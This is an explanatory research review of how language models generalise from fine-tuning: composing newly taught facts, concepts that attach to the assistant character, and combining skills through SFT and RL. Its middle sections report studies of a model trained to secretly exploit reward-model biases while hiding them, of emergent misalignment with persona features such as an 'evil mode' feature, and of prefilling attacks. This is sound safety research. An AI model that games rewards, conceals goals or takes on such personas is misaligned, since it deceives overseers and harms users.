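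In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested each hop separately in a similar model. The model could use a fact it had only seen singly as the first hop if the second fact had already appeared in training chains, but it could not use such a fact as the second hop. They found that when the model answers a question about a single fact, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers mostly pass it on to the output. Training on single facts therefore does not train the upper layers to look facts up.

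Zhang and colleagues largely repaired this by training the upper layers on single facts presented as activations instead of words. Passing the activations through the same layers twice also worked, because both hops could then use one stored copy of a fact. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) gives a more cautious assessment of models that reuse layers this way, and reports that a chaining mechanism learned through long training may not transfer to new facts as well as expected.

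### Why an old fact might help

In these small models, a fact can serve as the second hop only if the model has used it that way in training. This fits most of the results from pretrained models. Pretraining text probably gives a model many occasions to identify the creator of an indirectly described programming language, so the second hop in Kevin's chain is well practised. Training never required the model to use Hay's birthplace as a second hop, and the 450 demonstrations covered only other people's birthplaces. The link between Tokyo and tigers was new, but models had used it in statements about other people before they encountered the person in the test.

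The exception is the new mayor of Tokyo. OLMo could often connect this fact with the temple, even though it had never used the fact in a second hop. This may be because OLMo already had a well-developed representation of Tokyo. Many descriptions of the city activate that representation, and later layers can read many facts from it, so fine-tuning may only have had to add one more. Hay, an invented person who appeared in just two facts, had no such representation.

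If this is right, a model might combine two new facts when the bridge entity linking them is familiar. In the experiment that failed, the facts were new and the bridge entity was unfamiliar, so the result can't show which of these mattered. Researchers could separate them by teaching a model, in different documents, that John Doe lives in Tokyo and that Tokyo's mayor is Jane Roe, then asking who the mayor of John Doe's city is. They could also keep the invented bridge entities but include many more facts and chains about each one. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that their data may have given the models too little incentive to learn chaining.

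### Which old facts can support new ones

A model that knows a fact can't always build on it. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, made new relations by relabelling old ones. For example, they replaced each continent with an animal, so that Paris and Italy might both go with "crab" and Tokyo with "zebra". They fine-tuned models on these pairings, presented as details from a novel, without mentioning continents. They then tested whether a model that had learned "crab" for Paris would also give it for Munich.

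Mehri and Schütze compared the results with how well a simple linear classifier could predict the original answer, such as "Europe", from the model's activations before fine-tuning. Across 70 relations, the two measures correlated at 0.87 to 0.92 within each of eleven models. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after they controlled for how well the model recalled the original facts, the numbers of subjects and answers, and how common the subjects were in pretraining text.

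We should expect some correlation, because the classifier and the fine-tuned model have nearly the same task of sorting unseen places after learning from examples. The model could also succeed by attachment instead of chaining. It could tie "crab" directly to whatever the representations of Munich and Paris have in common, without going from Munich to Europe to "crab".

### Two-hop answers in newer models

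Most measurements from 2026 concern natural facts, which models learned in pretraining. Redwood Research found that Claude Opus 4 answered 31% of two-hop questions and 7% of three-hop questions without written reasoning, in the same tests where Gemini 3 Pro scored 60%. Opus 4 did better than the later Opus 4.5. One question asks which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age when he died. The model probably hasn't memorised the answer to such an odd question, but it learned both facts in pretraining, so the test doesn't show whether it could use a newly taught one.

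*Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports tests in which the prompt contained all the needed facts. It gave one person's birth year and said that another person was born in the same year, and the model had to give the second person's birth year. The models were trained from scratch, with up to 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of text, but none reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing. The tests didn't involve newly taught facts, but they show that combining facts can be hard for a model even when it doesn't have to retrieve them from its weights.

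*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) tests newly taught facts and finds a failure where Llama and OLMo had succeeded. After fine-tuning on a person's new citizenship, a model could state the new country, but when asked for the head of state of that person's country, it named the old country's. The question requires a new fact followed by an old one, as with Kevin and Python, but Kevin had no previous favourite language. Here, fine-tuning had stored the new country nearer the output, while the middle layers still represented the old one, and the second step, finding the head of state, used that middle-layer representation. Replacing a fact may therefore be harder than adding one.

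The paper also introduces a method for storing a new fact in a form that the second hop can use, without training on any two-hop questions. With this method, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Qwen3 models reportedly combined new facts more often than they combined facts from pretraining, on a set of questions they had previously failed. The method also worked on Balesni and colleagues' benchmark and in a 14-billion-parameter model. If other researchers can reproduce this, the failure to combine two new facts is due to how ordinary fine-tuning stores them, not to a fixed limit on what transformers can do without written reasoning.

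## Concepts that become part of the assistant's character

A newly learned fact about Kevin or the mayor of Tokyo affects a model's replies only when a question requires it. Fine-tuning can also tie a concept to the assistant, the character whose replies a chat model writes, so that the concept affects conversations on every subject. Researchers have mostly studied this with models they deliberately trained to misbehave.

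### A model with a hidden goal

During RL, a reward model scores the assistant's replies. If the reward model has a bias, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, the assistant can learn to exploit it. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to have the hidden goal of exploiting such biases. They first trained it on invented documents about a study that had found many of these biases, then used SFT and RL to make it exploit some of them but not others. They also penalised it for mentioning the biases.

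During the second stage, the model increasingly acted on biases that had appeared only in the documents. One was a supposed preference for poems followed by a verse about the poem. The researchers never trained the model to write these verses, but it added one about 85% of the time when asked for a one-line poem. It also became more likely to act on new biases described in the prompt, so it had learned something more general than a set of habits.

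Lindsey and colleagues used a dictionary of 10 million features to look for the concept behind this behaviour. They trained the dictionary on pretraining-style text, including the invented documents, but not on conversations. One feature responded to the fictional study and its biases. In the finished model, this feature was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, whatever the subject. When they removed the labels marking the human's and assistant's turns, it was active for only one of the 100 prompts, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris. Five related features were active in 19% to 100% of the conversations and at most 3% of the unlabelled prompts.

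This is a clear case of attachment, because the conversation format alone activates the concept. It is less clear which stage of training created the link, because Lindsey and colleagues compared two prompt formats in the finished model, and the documents may already have connected the biases with AI assistants. The second stage at least strengthened the concept's effect on behaviour, since the untrained habits became more common during that stage.

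The bias features work together with features for the subject of the conversation. In the attribution graphs, they combined with poetry features to promote the extra verse. Suppressing the bias features reduced the probability of that verse from about 48% to about 12%. In another example, the model listed some top law schools and then told the user to call 911 if they witnessed a crime (42% of 50 samples) or to vote (56%). Suppressing the bias features reduced these figures to 6% and 0%. The researchers had trained the model to encourage voting but not to recommend calling 911, so the concept also supported a habit the model wasn't trained to have.

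The chocolate habit, which the researchers had trained directly, worked differently. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". The bias features promoted this answer only weakly, less than features for herbs and other ingredients that have no particular connection with chocolate. Fine-tuning had apparently taught the model a rote rule for recipes alongside the general concept. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables", so the rule and the concept worked together. But the suppression pushed the features below zero, which does more than remove their contribution, so the change doesn't prove that the rote rule would have failed by itself.

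### Emergent misalignment

Marks and colleagues chose a concept and described it in the training documents. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on only a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 by fine-tuning an assistant on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. Afterwards, the assistant sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code.

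*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original figures. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6% of the time on a set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance. A second model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, so that gibberish was not counted.

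The most important control used the same insecure code but presented it as material for a security course. This largely removed the broad misalignment, which suggests that it came from what the code implied about its author rather than from the code itself. Supplying unsafe code to a teacher is part of an assistant's job, so it doesn't imply bad behavior the way secretly giving that code to a user does.

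### Persona features

OpenAI researchers proposed that harmful fine-tuning strengthens features for undesirable characters, or personas, which the model learned in pretraining. They used an SAE on GPT-4o and found a "toxic persona" feature that controlled emergent misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis in four open chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

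They trained some copies of each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and others on sound advice about the same subject. The copies trained on harmful advice gave misaligned answers to between 17% and 35% of unrelated questions, compared with at most 0.4% for the others. For each feature, the researchers then calculated

shift = average activity after harmful advice − average activity after sound advice

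Changes that come from learning about medicine, for example, appear in both terms and cancel out. Most of the features that shifted furthest had no obvious connection with alignment. But in all four models, training on harmful advice strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's restrictions). It also weakened features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity.

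Vetter and colleagues selected 126 features that seemed relevant and strengthened each one in well-behaved models. Only 25 produced misaligned but coherent answers. The strongest was a feature in Gemma 3 27B that responds to attempts to put an assistant into an "evil" mode. Strengthening it made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning of the same model. In the three models where the researchers tried random features from the same pool, the highest average rate of misaligned answers was 0.2%.

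Intervening on features could also reduce misalignment. In Llama trained on harmful medical advice, strengthening a single feature connected with the assistant's role reduced misaligned answers from 22.9% to 1.7%. However, suppressing some of the features that were best at causing misalignment did little to remove it, and the size of a feature's shift didn't predict how well it controlled behaviour. A persona feature can therefore produce misalignment even if fine-tuning didn't cause the misalignment through that feature.

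The well-behaved models could already respond to these features, so harmful fine-tuning didn't have to create them. But these were chat models, so some of the features might have come from earlier fine-tuning. To look for a source in pretraining, Vetter and colleagues ran a million web pages through the models. The "evil mode" feature responded most strongly to pages about villains, and other features to domination, abuse or a mocking tone. The models' developers haven't published their pretraining data, so these results show only that text of this kind could have taught the models these concepts.

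Training the models on these pages did not reproduce the effect. At most 4.6% of answers were misaligned, and many were incoherent, even after GPT-4o-mini had cleaned up the pages and the researchers had paired them with suitable prompts. When the models were trained on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote with the pages as inspiration, the rate reached 10.4% in Gemma 3, with few incoherent answers. Questions and answers inspired by random pages led to 4.0% misaligned answers at the same learning rate. Both the subject and the form or wording of the examples therefore mattered.

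Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning ties an existing persona to the assistant instead of teaching the model a new one. This would explain why training on web pages about villains isn't enough to misalign the assistant, since those pages don't present the villain as the assistant. Emergent misalignment would then be a case of attachment, like the hidden goal. But the researchers didn't separate the effect of the question-and-answer format from the effect of using model-written text, so a difference in wording could also be responsible.

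### Removing the persona during training

If fine-tuning relies on an existing persona, blocking that persona should prevent the misalignment from forming. Nadaf tested this in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Before any harmful training, Nadaf gave the model the same response twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Because the response was identical, the difference between the activations reflected who was supposed to be speaking.

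From many such differences, Nadaf extracted four directions for each of four subjects, including code and sport. Together, the four directions for a subject define a small subspace of the model's 5,120-dimensional activations. The overlap between two of these subspaces is

overlap = (cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + cos²θ₃ + cos²θ₄) / 4

where the angles θ measure how closely their directions can be matched. The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and averages 4/5,120, or about 0.0008, for random ones. Between subjects, it averaged 0.51. The model therefore represented recklessness in a similar way whether the speaker was discussing code or sport. This alone doesn't single out personas, because subspaces for writing style overlapped even more, at 0.80. But the directions shared by the persona subspaces lay mostly outside those shared by the style subspaces.

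Nadaf then removed the persona subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning on harmful advice. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona subspace to the model without any harmful fine-tuning produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. Removing the subspace only after fine-tuning reduced misalignment by about a third, so the trained model probably had other ways to express it, or the later removal was less effective.

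An important weakness of the prevention result is that removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the harmful advice it was being trained on. The intervention may have made the model unable to play any bad character, leaving no narrow lesson to generalise. The random subspace is also a weak comparison, because the model may hardly use it. Nadaf reports that Drake and Eberstadt found similar results at two other model sizes, so the prevention is less likely to be peculiar to one model.

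The persona subspace also overlaps with a direction for the assistant character that Lu and colleagues described in 2026, with an average cosine of 0.565, so removing the subspace could have worked by disrupting the assistant in general. Nadaf repeated the experiment after excluding the part of the subspace that overlapped with the assistant direction, and misaligned answers still fell to zero.

Fine-tuning may have assembled the assistant character from characters in pretraining text, such as patient teachers and cautious doctors, but the overlap doesn't establish this. To find out, researchers would have to apply the tests for a composite concept, starting with whether the base model already represents those characters. Nadaf's experiments can't show whether it does, because they began with a chat model.

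### Leakage into nearby features

*Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) explains the same behaviour by the overlap between a model's features. Strengthening one feature may also strengthen others that point in similar directions. This explanation doesn't assume that the model infers a character.

Suppose that fine-tuning on insecure code moves the activations by an amount α along the direction d_code. A toxic feature with direction d_toxic then changes by about

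change in toxic feature ≈ α (d_code · d_toxic)

If both directions have length one, the product in brackets is their cosine similarity. With a cosine of 0.2, increasing the code feature by 10 units would increase the toxic feature by about 2. With a cosine of 0.05, the increase would be only 0.5, which might be too small to activate the toxic feature.

The researchers compared features for insecure code, secure code and toxic text in five open models. The average similarity to toxic features was between 0.14 and 0.30 for insecure code and between 0.04 and 0.08 for secure code. Features for incorrect health, career and legal advice were also closer to toxic features than those for correct advice. This fits the leakage account, but we would also expect it if both kinds of feature described something an untrustworthy person might write.

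The similarity between a model's insecure-code features and its toxic features doesn't consistently predict how misaligned the model becomes after training on insecure code. Within the Gemma 2 family, models with higher similarity gave more misaligned answers. But Llama 3.1 8B had the highest similarity of all the models, 0.30, and gave 35 misaligned answers, while gpt-oss-20b had a similarity of 0.17 and gave 81. This comparison isn't decisive, because models from different families differ in many other ways.

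Minegishi and colleagues also used the idea to choose training data. They mixed secure and insecure code, then removed the half of the examples closest to toxic features. Gemma-2-2B gave 57 misaligned answers after training on the remaining half, compared with 87 after training on the full mixture and 84 when half was removed at random. Filtering with a language model's judgements gave 59. The measurement is useful for finding risky examples, but the experiment doesn't show that leakage caused the misalignment, because both filters may simply have removed more of the insecure code. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is mainly correlational and that they haven't tested the effect of moving the features closer together or further apart.

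### How to tell the explanations apart

Both accounts can be partly right. Persona features may be among the toxic features near insecure code, and pretraining may have placed them there because careless or malicious people write such code. The accounts differ on which features should change. If training leaks to nearby features, it should strengthen each one in proportion to its closeness, whatever the feature means. If the model learns that the assistant is an untrustworthy character, other features of that character should become stronger even when they are far from the features for code.

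Researchers could therefore compare nearby features unrelated to character with distant features related to it. They could also add the insecure-code directions to a model with no harmful training. If leakage is enough to cause misalignment, the model should start to give misaligned answers, and removing the part of those directions that overlaps with toxic features should stop those answers.

The security-course control supports the persona account, because the code is the same and only its purpose changes. The leakage account could also explain the result if a different purpose activates different features, so that training pushes the model in a different direction. Nadaf's experiments make the control harder to interpret. Before any training, Nadaf calculated how the first update would change the model's preference for misaligned answers. Insecure code pushed the model towards them more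 than the same code with an educational purpose, but the difference was only about 7% of the push common to both. Ordinary harmless conversations pushed the model towards misaligned answers even more strongly than insecure code did.

The original pattern also did not appear in Nadaf's finished models. Those trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the educational version. The evidence that the model responds to the author's intentions is therefore weaker here than in the original experiment.

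Another test spreads a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects. If the model is inferring a character, bad advice about four subjects should be stronger evidence than the same amount about one. If training merely accumulates side effects, spreading the data might dilute them. A mixture of four subjects gave 26.9% misaligned answers, compared with an average of 15.4% for single subjects, but the difference was not statistically reliable. A more sensitive measure, the change in the log-probability of misaligned answers, was larger for the mixture than for the four separately trained updates added together. The result reversed when Nadaf also included the change in the log-probability of good answers.

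*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) raises a third possibility, that harmful training damages the model's ability to keep different characters distinct and consistent. The assistant might then behave badly without taking on one particular bad character. The paper proposes testing this by combining harmful fine-tuning with a second objective that preserves how the model answers questionnaires as various characters. If the assistant still becomes more harmful while the other characters remain distinct, this damage isn't necessary for the harmful behavior.

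### Harmless training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can change the assistant's character even when the training examples contain nothing harmful. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tracked four chat models along seven directions, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. Across 48 training runs, a single axis explained 78.6% of the variation in how the models moved. This axis corresponded mainly to becoming less harmless, less helpful and more power-seeking.

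In Llama and Gemma, training on school maths problems moved the model in almost the same direction as training on harmful medical advice, but not as far. In Mistral and Qwen, both the distance and the direction differed. Some of what looks like a bad persona may therefore be a general weakening of the assistant character, which almost any fine-tuning can cause. But distance along this axis doesn't fully explain misalignment, since two Llama runs moved about equally far and one gave 4.0% misaligned answers while the other gave 29.2%. The other directions helped to distinguish them.

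Harmless training examples can also affect the assistant's character. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers trained a model to give nineteenth-century bird names. Afterwards, the model acted as though it belonged to the nineteenth century in other conversations too. A natural explanation is that it attached an existing concept of the period to the assistant, though the change in behaviour doesn't show how it did so.

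Terry tested whether training a model to favour certain sports teams would similarly change its political opinions. Terry trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to name favourite teams from the American South and another to name teams from coastal states, using fewer than 100 examples for each. Terry expected the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal, and asked both to rate their agreement with nine political positions on a scale from 0 to 9.

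Training changed the models' answers considerably, but not as predicted. The original model gave a single rating with over 95% probability on eight of the nine questions, while the trained copies spread their answers much more widely. Both copies sometimes rated their support for gay marriage at 1, where the original almost always gave 9, and often rated their support for the US immigration enforcement agency at 0, where the original gave 5. But the two copies usually resembled each other, and neither leaned clearly to one side.

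If the models had inferred a regional character, training on different regions should have produced different politics. Terry suggests that the examples may simply have taught the assistant to express opinions, which the original model tended to avoid. The training may also have made the assistant less coherent. The copies' explanations of their ratings sometimes contradicted the ratings or gave a different number as the intended one. One explanation of a rating on abortion was "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection". A wide change in behaviour is therefore not enough to show that a model has adopted a new character.

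### The same training on different checkpoints

If fine-tuning attaches existing concepts to the assistant, its effect should depend on which concepts the model has and how they are connected. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this by applying the same insecure-code training to different checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during pretraining. They measured how much probability each checkpoint gave to misaligned answers to unrelated multiple-choice questions. Some checkpoints became more misaligned and others became slightly safer, and the direction of the effect reversed repeatedly over the course of pretraining.

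Since the fine-tuning data were the same, the data alone can't explain the difference. Wen and colleagues averaged their results over four random seeds, so chance is a less likely explanation. They suggest that the existing representations that support broad generalisation can suddenly break down or recover during pretraining. The checkpoints also differed in how well they could learn the identity of a hidden city or function, a task that also depends on existing concepts.

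A related test used prompts instead of fine-tuning. The researchers gave each checkpoint roughly 90 ordinary facts about Hitler's life without naming him, then asked it to answer as the person described. After 2 trillion tokens of pretraining, OLMo 3 32B gave the right name about 90% of the time, but its accuracy on further questions, such as the name of his doctor, varied between 20% and 95% across checkpoints. The model could apparently identify the character consistently without reliably connecting him to other facts.

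It isn't clear which structure in the model matters when it is fine-tuned on insecure code. Wen and colleagues give a bad persona as one example of what could connect such code with other bad behaviour, but the distances between features could also change during pretraining. Researchers could measure both at each pretraining checkpoint, before fine-tuning, and see which better predicts the result. They could also fine-tune each checkpoint on secure code to see how much of the change comes from the security flaws and how much from fine-tuning in general.

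The starting checkpoint also affects attempts to make an assistant safer. Wen and colleagues trained two checkpoints of OLMo 3 32B on the same 49,000 general examples and 1,000 safety examples. They then tested the assistants with prefilling attacks, in which an attacker writes the beginning of a harmful reply and lets the model continue. The assistant trained from the checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens scored 53% for robustness, while the one from the checkpoint at 4.9 trillion scored only 21%, despite its additional pretraining. The researchers had chosen these two checkpoints because the earlier one generalised better on their other tests.

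## Combining skills through imitation and reward

Researchers can also teach a model separate skills and test whether it can use them together. Unlike with two-hop questions, which the model had to answer immediately, it can usually write out its reasoning in these experiments, so it doesn't have to keep intermediate results in its activations. It still has to recognise that a problem calls for several skills, apply them in the right order and use each result correctly in the next step.

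The main dispute is about reinforcement learning (RL). In some experiments, rewarding a model for correct final answers was enough to teach it to combine skills it already had. In others, RL achieved nothing unless the model had first imitated some examples of combined skills.

### Learning combinations from examples

Early work on this question used ordinary text. In Skill-Mix, an evaluation from 2023, a model must write a short text that shows several specified skills at once, such as using a metaphor and committing a logical fallacy. In 2024, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues studied whether smaller models could learn to combine many skills from examples that combined fewer. Such tests can also include skills left out of fine-tuning, to check whether a model has learned more than particular combinations. But a metaphor and a fallacy can appear together without either depending on the other. Programs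 and mathematics allow a stricter test, because one step's output can become the next step's input and a computer can check the result.

In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand (2026) fine-tuned models to write programs that transform grids of numbers. The model is given example inputs and outputs and has to find a program that fits them, using a library of 119 basic operations. Some programs with two operations don't require a combination, because a single operation does the same thing. Mirroring a grid vertically and then horizontally, for example, is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees. The inputs can also fail to show that a second operation is needed. If a grid looks the same after rotation, "recolour, then rotate" can't be told apart from "recolour".

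When Ma and Anand removed both kinds of shortcut from the training examples, an 8-billion-parameter model solved 18.3% of new two-step problems in at least one of 64 attempts. It solved 6.9% when the training programs required two operations but their inputs and outputs might not show this, and at most 0.6% when a single operation could replace the training program. Increasing the number of good examples from 0 to just 250 raised the success rate from 0% to 33.6%.

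The solutions covered 139 of the 427 pairs of operations in the test, so the model hadn't just memorised a few pairs. The number of those 139 pairs that were absent from training would be more informative. Even so, a few hundred examples taught the model to search for two-step programs, while far more practice with single operations did not.

### Rewarding combinations of known functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, found that RL can teach a model to combine functions without any worked examples of combinations. They gave 25 simple text operations meaningless names such as "func_16", so that a model couldn't guess what each one did. One operation removes repeated neighbouring letters, and another adds a mirror image of the word. The order matters, because removing repeats from "moon" and then mirroring gives "monnom", while mirroring first gives "monom".

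The researchers first taught Llama 3.1 8B Instruct each function separately. They had the model solve problems with the function's code in the prompt, kept its correct solutions and removed the code from the prompts. They then fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of these examples, so it had to learn what each function's name meant. In the second stage, the model saw only the names. They divided the functions into two groups, trained the model on one group and tested it on combinations from the other. The model knew all the functions in the test but hadn't practised combining them.

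| Second-stage training | Accuracy on two functions | Accuracy on three functions |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | Below 25% | Near 0% |
| RL on pairs of functions | 64% | 27% |
| Imitating its own correct solutions to pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |

RL on pairs of functions also raised accuracy on combinations of four from about 1% to 15%, even though the model had never practised more than two at a time. RL on single functions raised accuracy on those functions to about 90%, but didn't bring a similar improvement on combinations of four.

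The imitation method in the last row is called rejection fine-tuning. The model attempts each problem, the researchers discard the wrong answers, and the model learns to imitate the rest. Rejection fine-tuning uses the same problems as RL but trains only on successes, while RL also makes unsuccessful attempts less likely. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* describes a similar difference in a small model trained on rules for rewriting strings of symbols. With rejection fine-tuning, the model improved early and then stalled, and it produced many apparent shortcuts that were often invalid. With RL, it concentrated on valid steps it could reuse.

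The kinds of errors that Yuan and colleagues' models made also changed. On problems that combined three functions, more than half of the answers after RL on single functions ignored the combination, for example by analysing only one function, while none did after RL on pairs. Most of the remaining errors (55% of all answers) came from applying a single function incorrectly within an otherwise correct plan. Gemini 2.5 Pro classified the answers, so the exact shares depend on its judgement, but the change is large.

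The first stage may have created part of the problem that RL solved. Training on more than 100,000 examples with one function each could easily teach a model to look for only one. Llama's pretraining data presumably also included many nested function calls, since they are common in code. RL may therefore have restored an old ability and connected it to the new functions. To test this, researchers could give the original Llama the code for two functions and measure how often it combines them correctly.

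### Rewarding the parts separately

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) also found, in *OMEGA*, that RL on separate mathematical skills did little to improve a model's ability to combine them. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two kinds of problem at a time, then tested it on problems that required both skills. RL often improved the separate skills considerably. For instance, accuracy on questions about rotating polygons rose by nearly 70 percentage points from 13%. On combined problems, the gains were usually absent or small, at around 6 points.

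The size of the gain depended on which skills were paired. Scores on combined problems rose by 7.5 and 15 points for the two most successful pairings. Replacing one skill with a related one shrank the gain, and replacing both often eliminated or reversed it. Sun and colleagues conclude that RL can help a model combine skills if the skills are closely related and the model has been trained on them enough.

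Yuan and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that the results were weak because the training never rewarded combining skills. Their experiment with single functions supports this.

Some of the *OMEGA* problems also require more than using one skill after another. In one example, the training problems ask for the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers or the real roots of a polynomial. The test problem asks for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials:

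x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 = (x² + 1)(x³ − 1)

x⁴ − 3x² − 4 = (x² + 1)(x² − 4)

The answer is x² + 1, which has no real roots. A model that applied the trained skills literally would find the root 1 for the first polynomial and the roots 2 and −2 for the second, and answer that they have nothing in common. To solve the problem, a model has to use the fact that polynomials can share factors, much as whole numbers do. Sun and colleagues chose their problems to require this kind of integration, so their results are weaker evidence about whether RL can teach a model to chain skills.

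### Does RL need examples to build on?

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) did reward the model for combining skills, but found no benefit unless it had already imitated some combinations. They used arithmetic modulo 11, in which numbers wrap round to 0 after 10, and replaced the numbers with arbitrary symbols so that the model couldn't rely on familiar sums. Some problems gave a starting number and asked for the result of several operations, while others gave the result and asked for the starting number.

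The researchers fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on worked solutions to both kinds of problem, each with two to five steps. For some copies, they added examples that joined two one-step problems, so that the answer to one became a number in the other. They then used RL to train all the copies on chains of three to five problems. The copies fine-tuned on two-part chains improved substantially, and the others didn't improve at all. Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge that this result is in tension with those for string functions.

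One possible explanation is the difficulty of the combinations that the model first met in RL. The algorithms in these studies compare several attempts at each problem, and when every attempt fails, there is no success to reinforce. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Yuan and colleagues used 16 attempts per problem. Before RL, their model solved about 5% of the three-function problems. If all of these were equally hard, 16 attempts would include a success 56% of the time, and the two-function problems used in training were presumably easier. Krishnamurthy and colleagues used eight attempts per problem and began with chains of three to five problems. If their model trained without examples of chains succeeded 0.1% of the time, only 0.8% of groups of eight attempts would include a success. Imitating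 two-part chains could have raised the success rate enough for RL to start working.

In a more extreme case, Ma and Anand found that RL left the success rate on two-step programs at 0% when the preceding SFT contained only one-step programs. Their task is also harder to begin, because the model had to find a suitable pair among 119 operations, whereas a nested function call specifies which functions to use and in what order. When SFT included good two-step examples, RL raised the success rate by 2.1 percentage points with 64 attempts per problem, but made no difference with 256 or more.

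The studies also differ in what they count as a single skill. In Krishnamurthy and colleagues' experiment, even the models without two-part examples had learned to carry results through as many as five arithmetic steps. RL could extend these sequences. In one group of models, which had learned only to work backwards from the result to the starting number, RL on problems with six to nine steps raised accuracy on problems of that length from 38.9% to 96.0%. RL on problems with two to five steps did not help with the longer problems. But RL did not produce a new kind of sequence, in which the answer to one complete problem became part of another.

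In the symbol-rewriting experiment, the small model had practised chains of single rewrites in pretraining. During RL, it first became more reliable at these rewrites and then learned to combine them, including in ways that were rare in the pretrained model's answers. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports that this required pretraining that not only exposed the model to the individual rewrites but also organised them into procedures that RL could shorten.

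The string functions show that RL doesn't always need worked examples of the target combination during fine-tuning. But the model must succeed at least occasionally, and earlier experience with similar procedures is one way to achieve this. The remaining disagreement could also have other causes, since Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model was much smaller than Yuan and colleagues' and had practised a fixed style of solution for 20 rounds. Researchers could settle it by training one model on both tasks, with and without imitated pairs, and starting RL with pairs in some runs and longer chains in others.

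### Single operations and sequences

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, compared RL on single operations with RL on sequences, using the same model and the same number of training steps. Their tasks involve data structures, which are ways of organising information in a computer, such as lists and trees. A single operation might insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from 0. A sequence might then delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1:

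[1, 2, 3] → [1, 2, 4, 3] → [2, 4, 3] → [2, 5, 4, 3]

The researchers distinguish three levels of combination. They represent each task as a graph in which each node is one use of a skill and each arrow carries the result of one use to a later one.

1. A single-skill chain repeats one operation, such as insertion. The model has to keep the list correct for many steps.
2. A multi-skill chain mixes operations, such as insertion and deletion. The model also has to switch between skills.
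3. A branch-merge graph splits the work into separate parts and later joins them. The model also has to retrieve results from different places in its earlier reasoning.

Finding the largest sum of consecutive numbers in [2, −1, 3, −5] illustrates the third level. The largest sum is 2 in the left half and 3 in the right half, but 4 in the whole list, from 2 − 1 + 3. To find it, a model that handles the halves separately has to add the largest sum that ends at the right edge of the left half, 1, to the largest sum that starts at the left edge of the right half, 3. The researchers' task repeats such merges until they cover the whole list.

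He et al. trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on problems of length 5 to 10 and tested it on lengths up to 30. RL on single operations usually improved those operations but gave only small gains on single-skill chains and little or none on multi-skill chains. RL on sequences improved both the sequences and the single operations. OLMo 3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same asymmetry on multi-skill chains.

At the third level, all versions of the model performed the separate operations almost perfectly. But the accuracy of the version trained on those operations fell to almost zero on longer combined problems. Training on combined problems helped substantially, although accuracy still fell steeply as the problems got longer.

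A sequence of ten operations provides more practice than a single operation, so equal training steps don't mean equal practice. This could explain part of the difference on the simpler tasks, but it is a poor explanation at the third level, where the model had little left to learn about the separate operations.

The researchers also looked at whether the problem was switching between skills or the number of steps. As the number of switches between insertion and deletion increased, the model trained on single operations performed about the same as the original model, while the model trained on sequences did better. But only 30% of the operations were deletions, so sequences with many switches also tend to contain more deletions. A cleaner test would keep the length and the number of deletions fixed and change only the order of the operations.

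He and colleagues then compared RL with SFT on multi-skill chains. A program wrote the SFT examples from templates that explained every insertion and deletion. SFT worked well on problems of the same length as those in training but much worse on longer ones, where RL did better. The SFT model also had to imitate the templates' fixed wording, which may have made it less flexible. Fixed wording can't explain why imitation failed with string functions, because there the model learned from solutions it had written itself.

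SFT remains useful for showing a model something it almost never does by itself, as in Ma and Anand's experiment. RL seems better at making an occasional success reliable, and sometimes at extending it to longer problems.

These findings favour training data that contain combinations of skills. Not all of these combinations have to be written from scratch. *Composition-RL* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) proposes joining existing problems with checkable answers into harder ones for RL.

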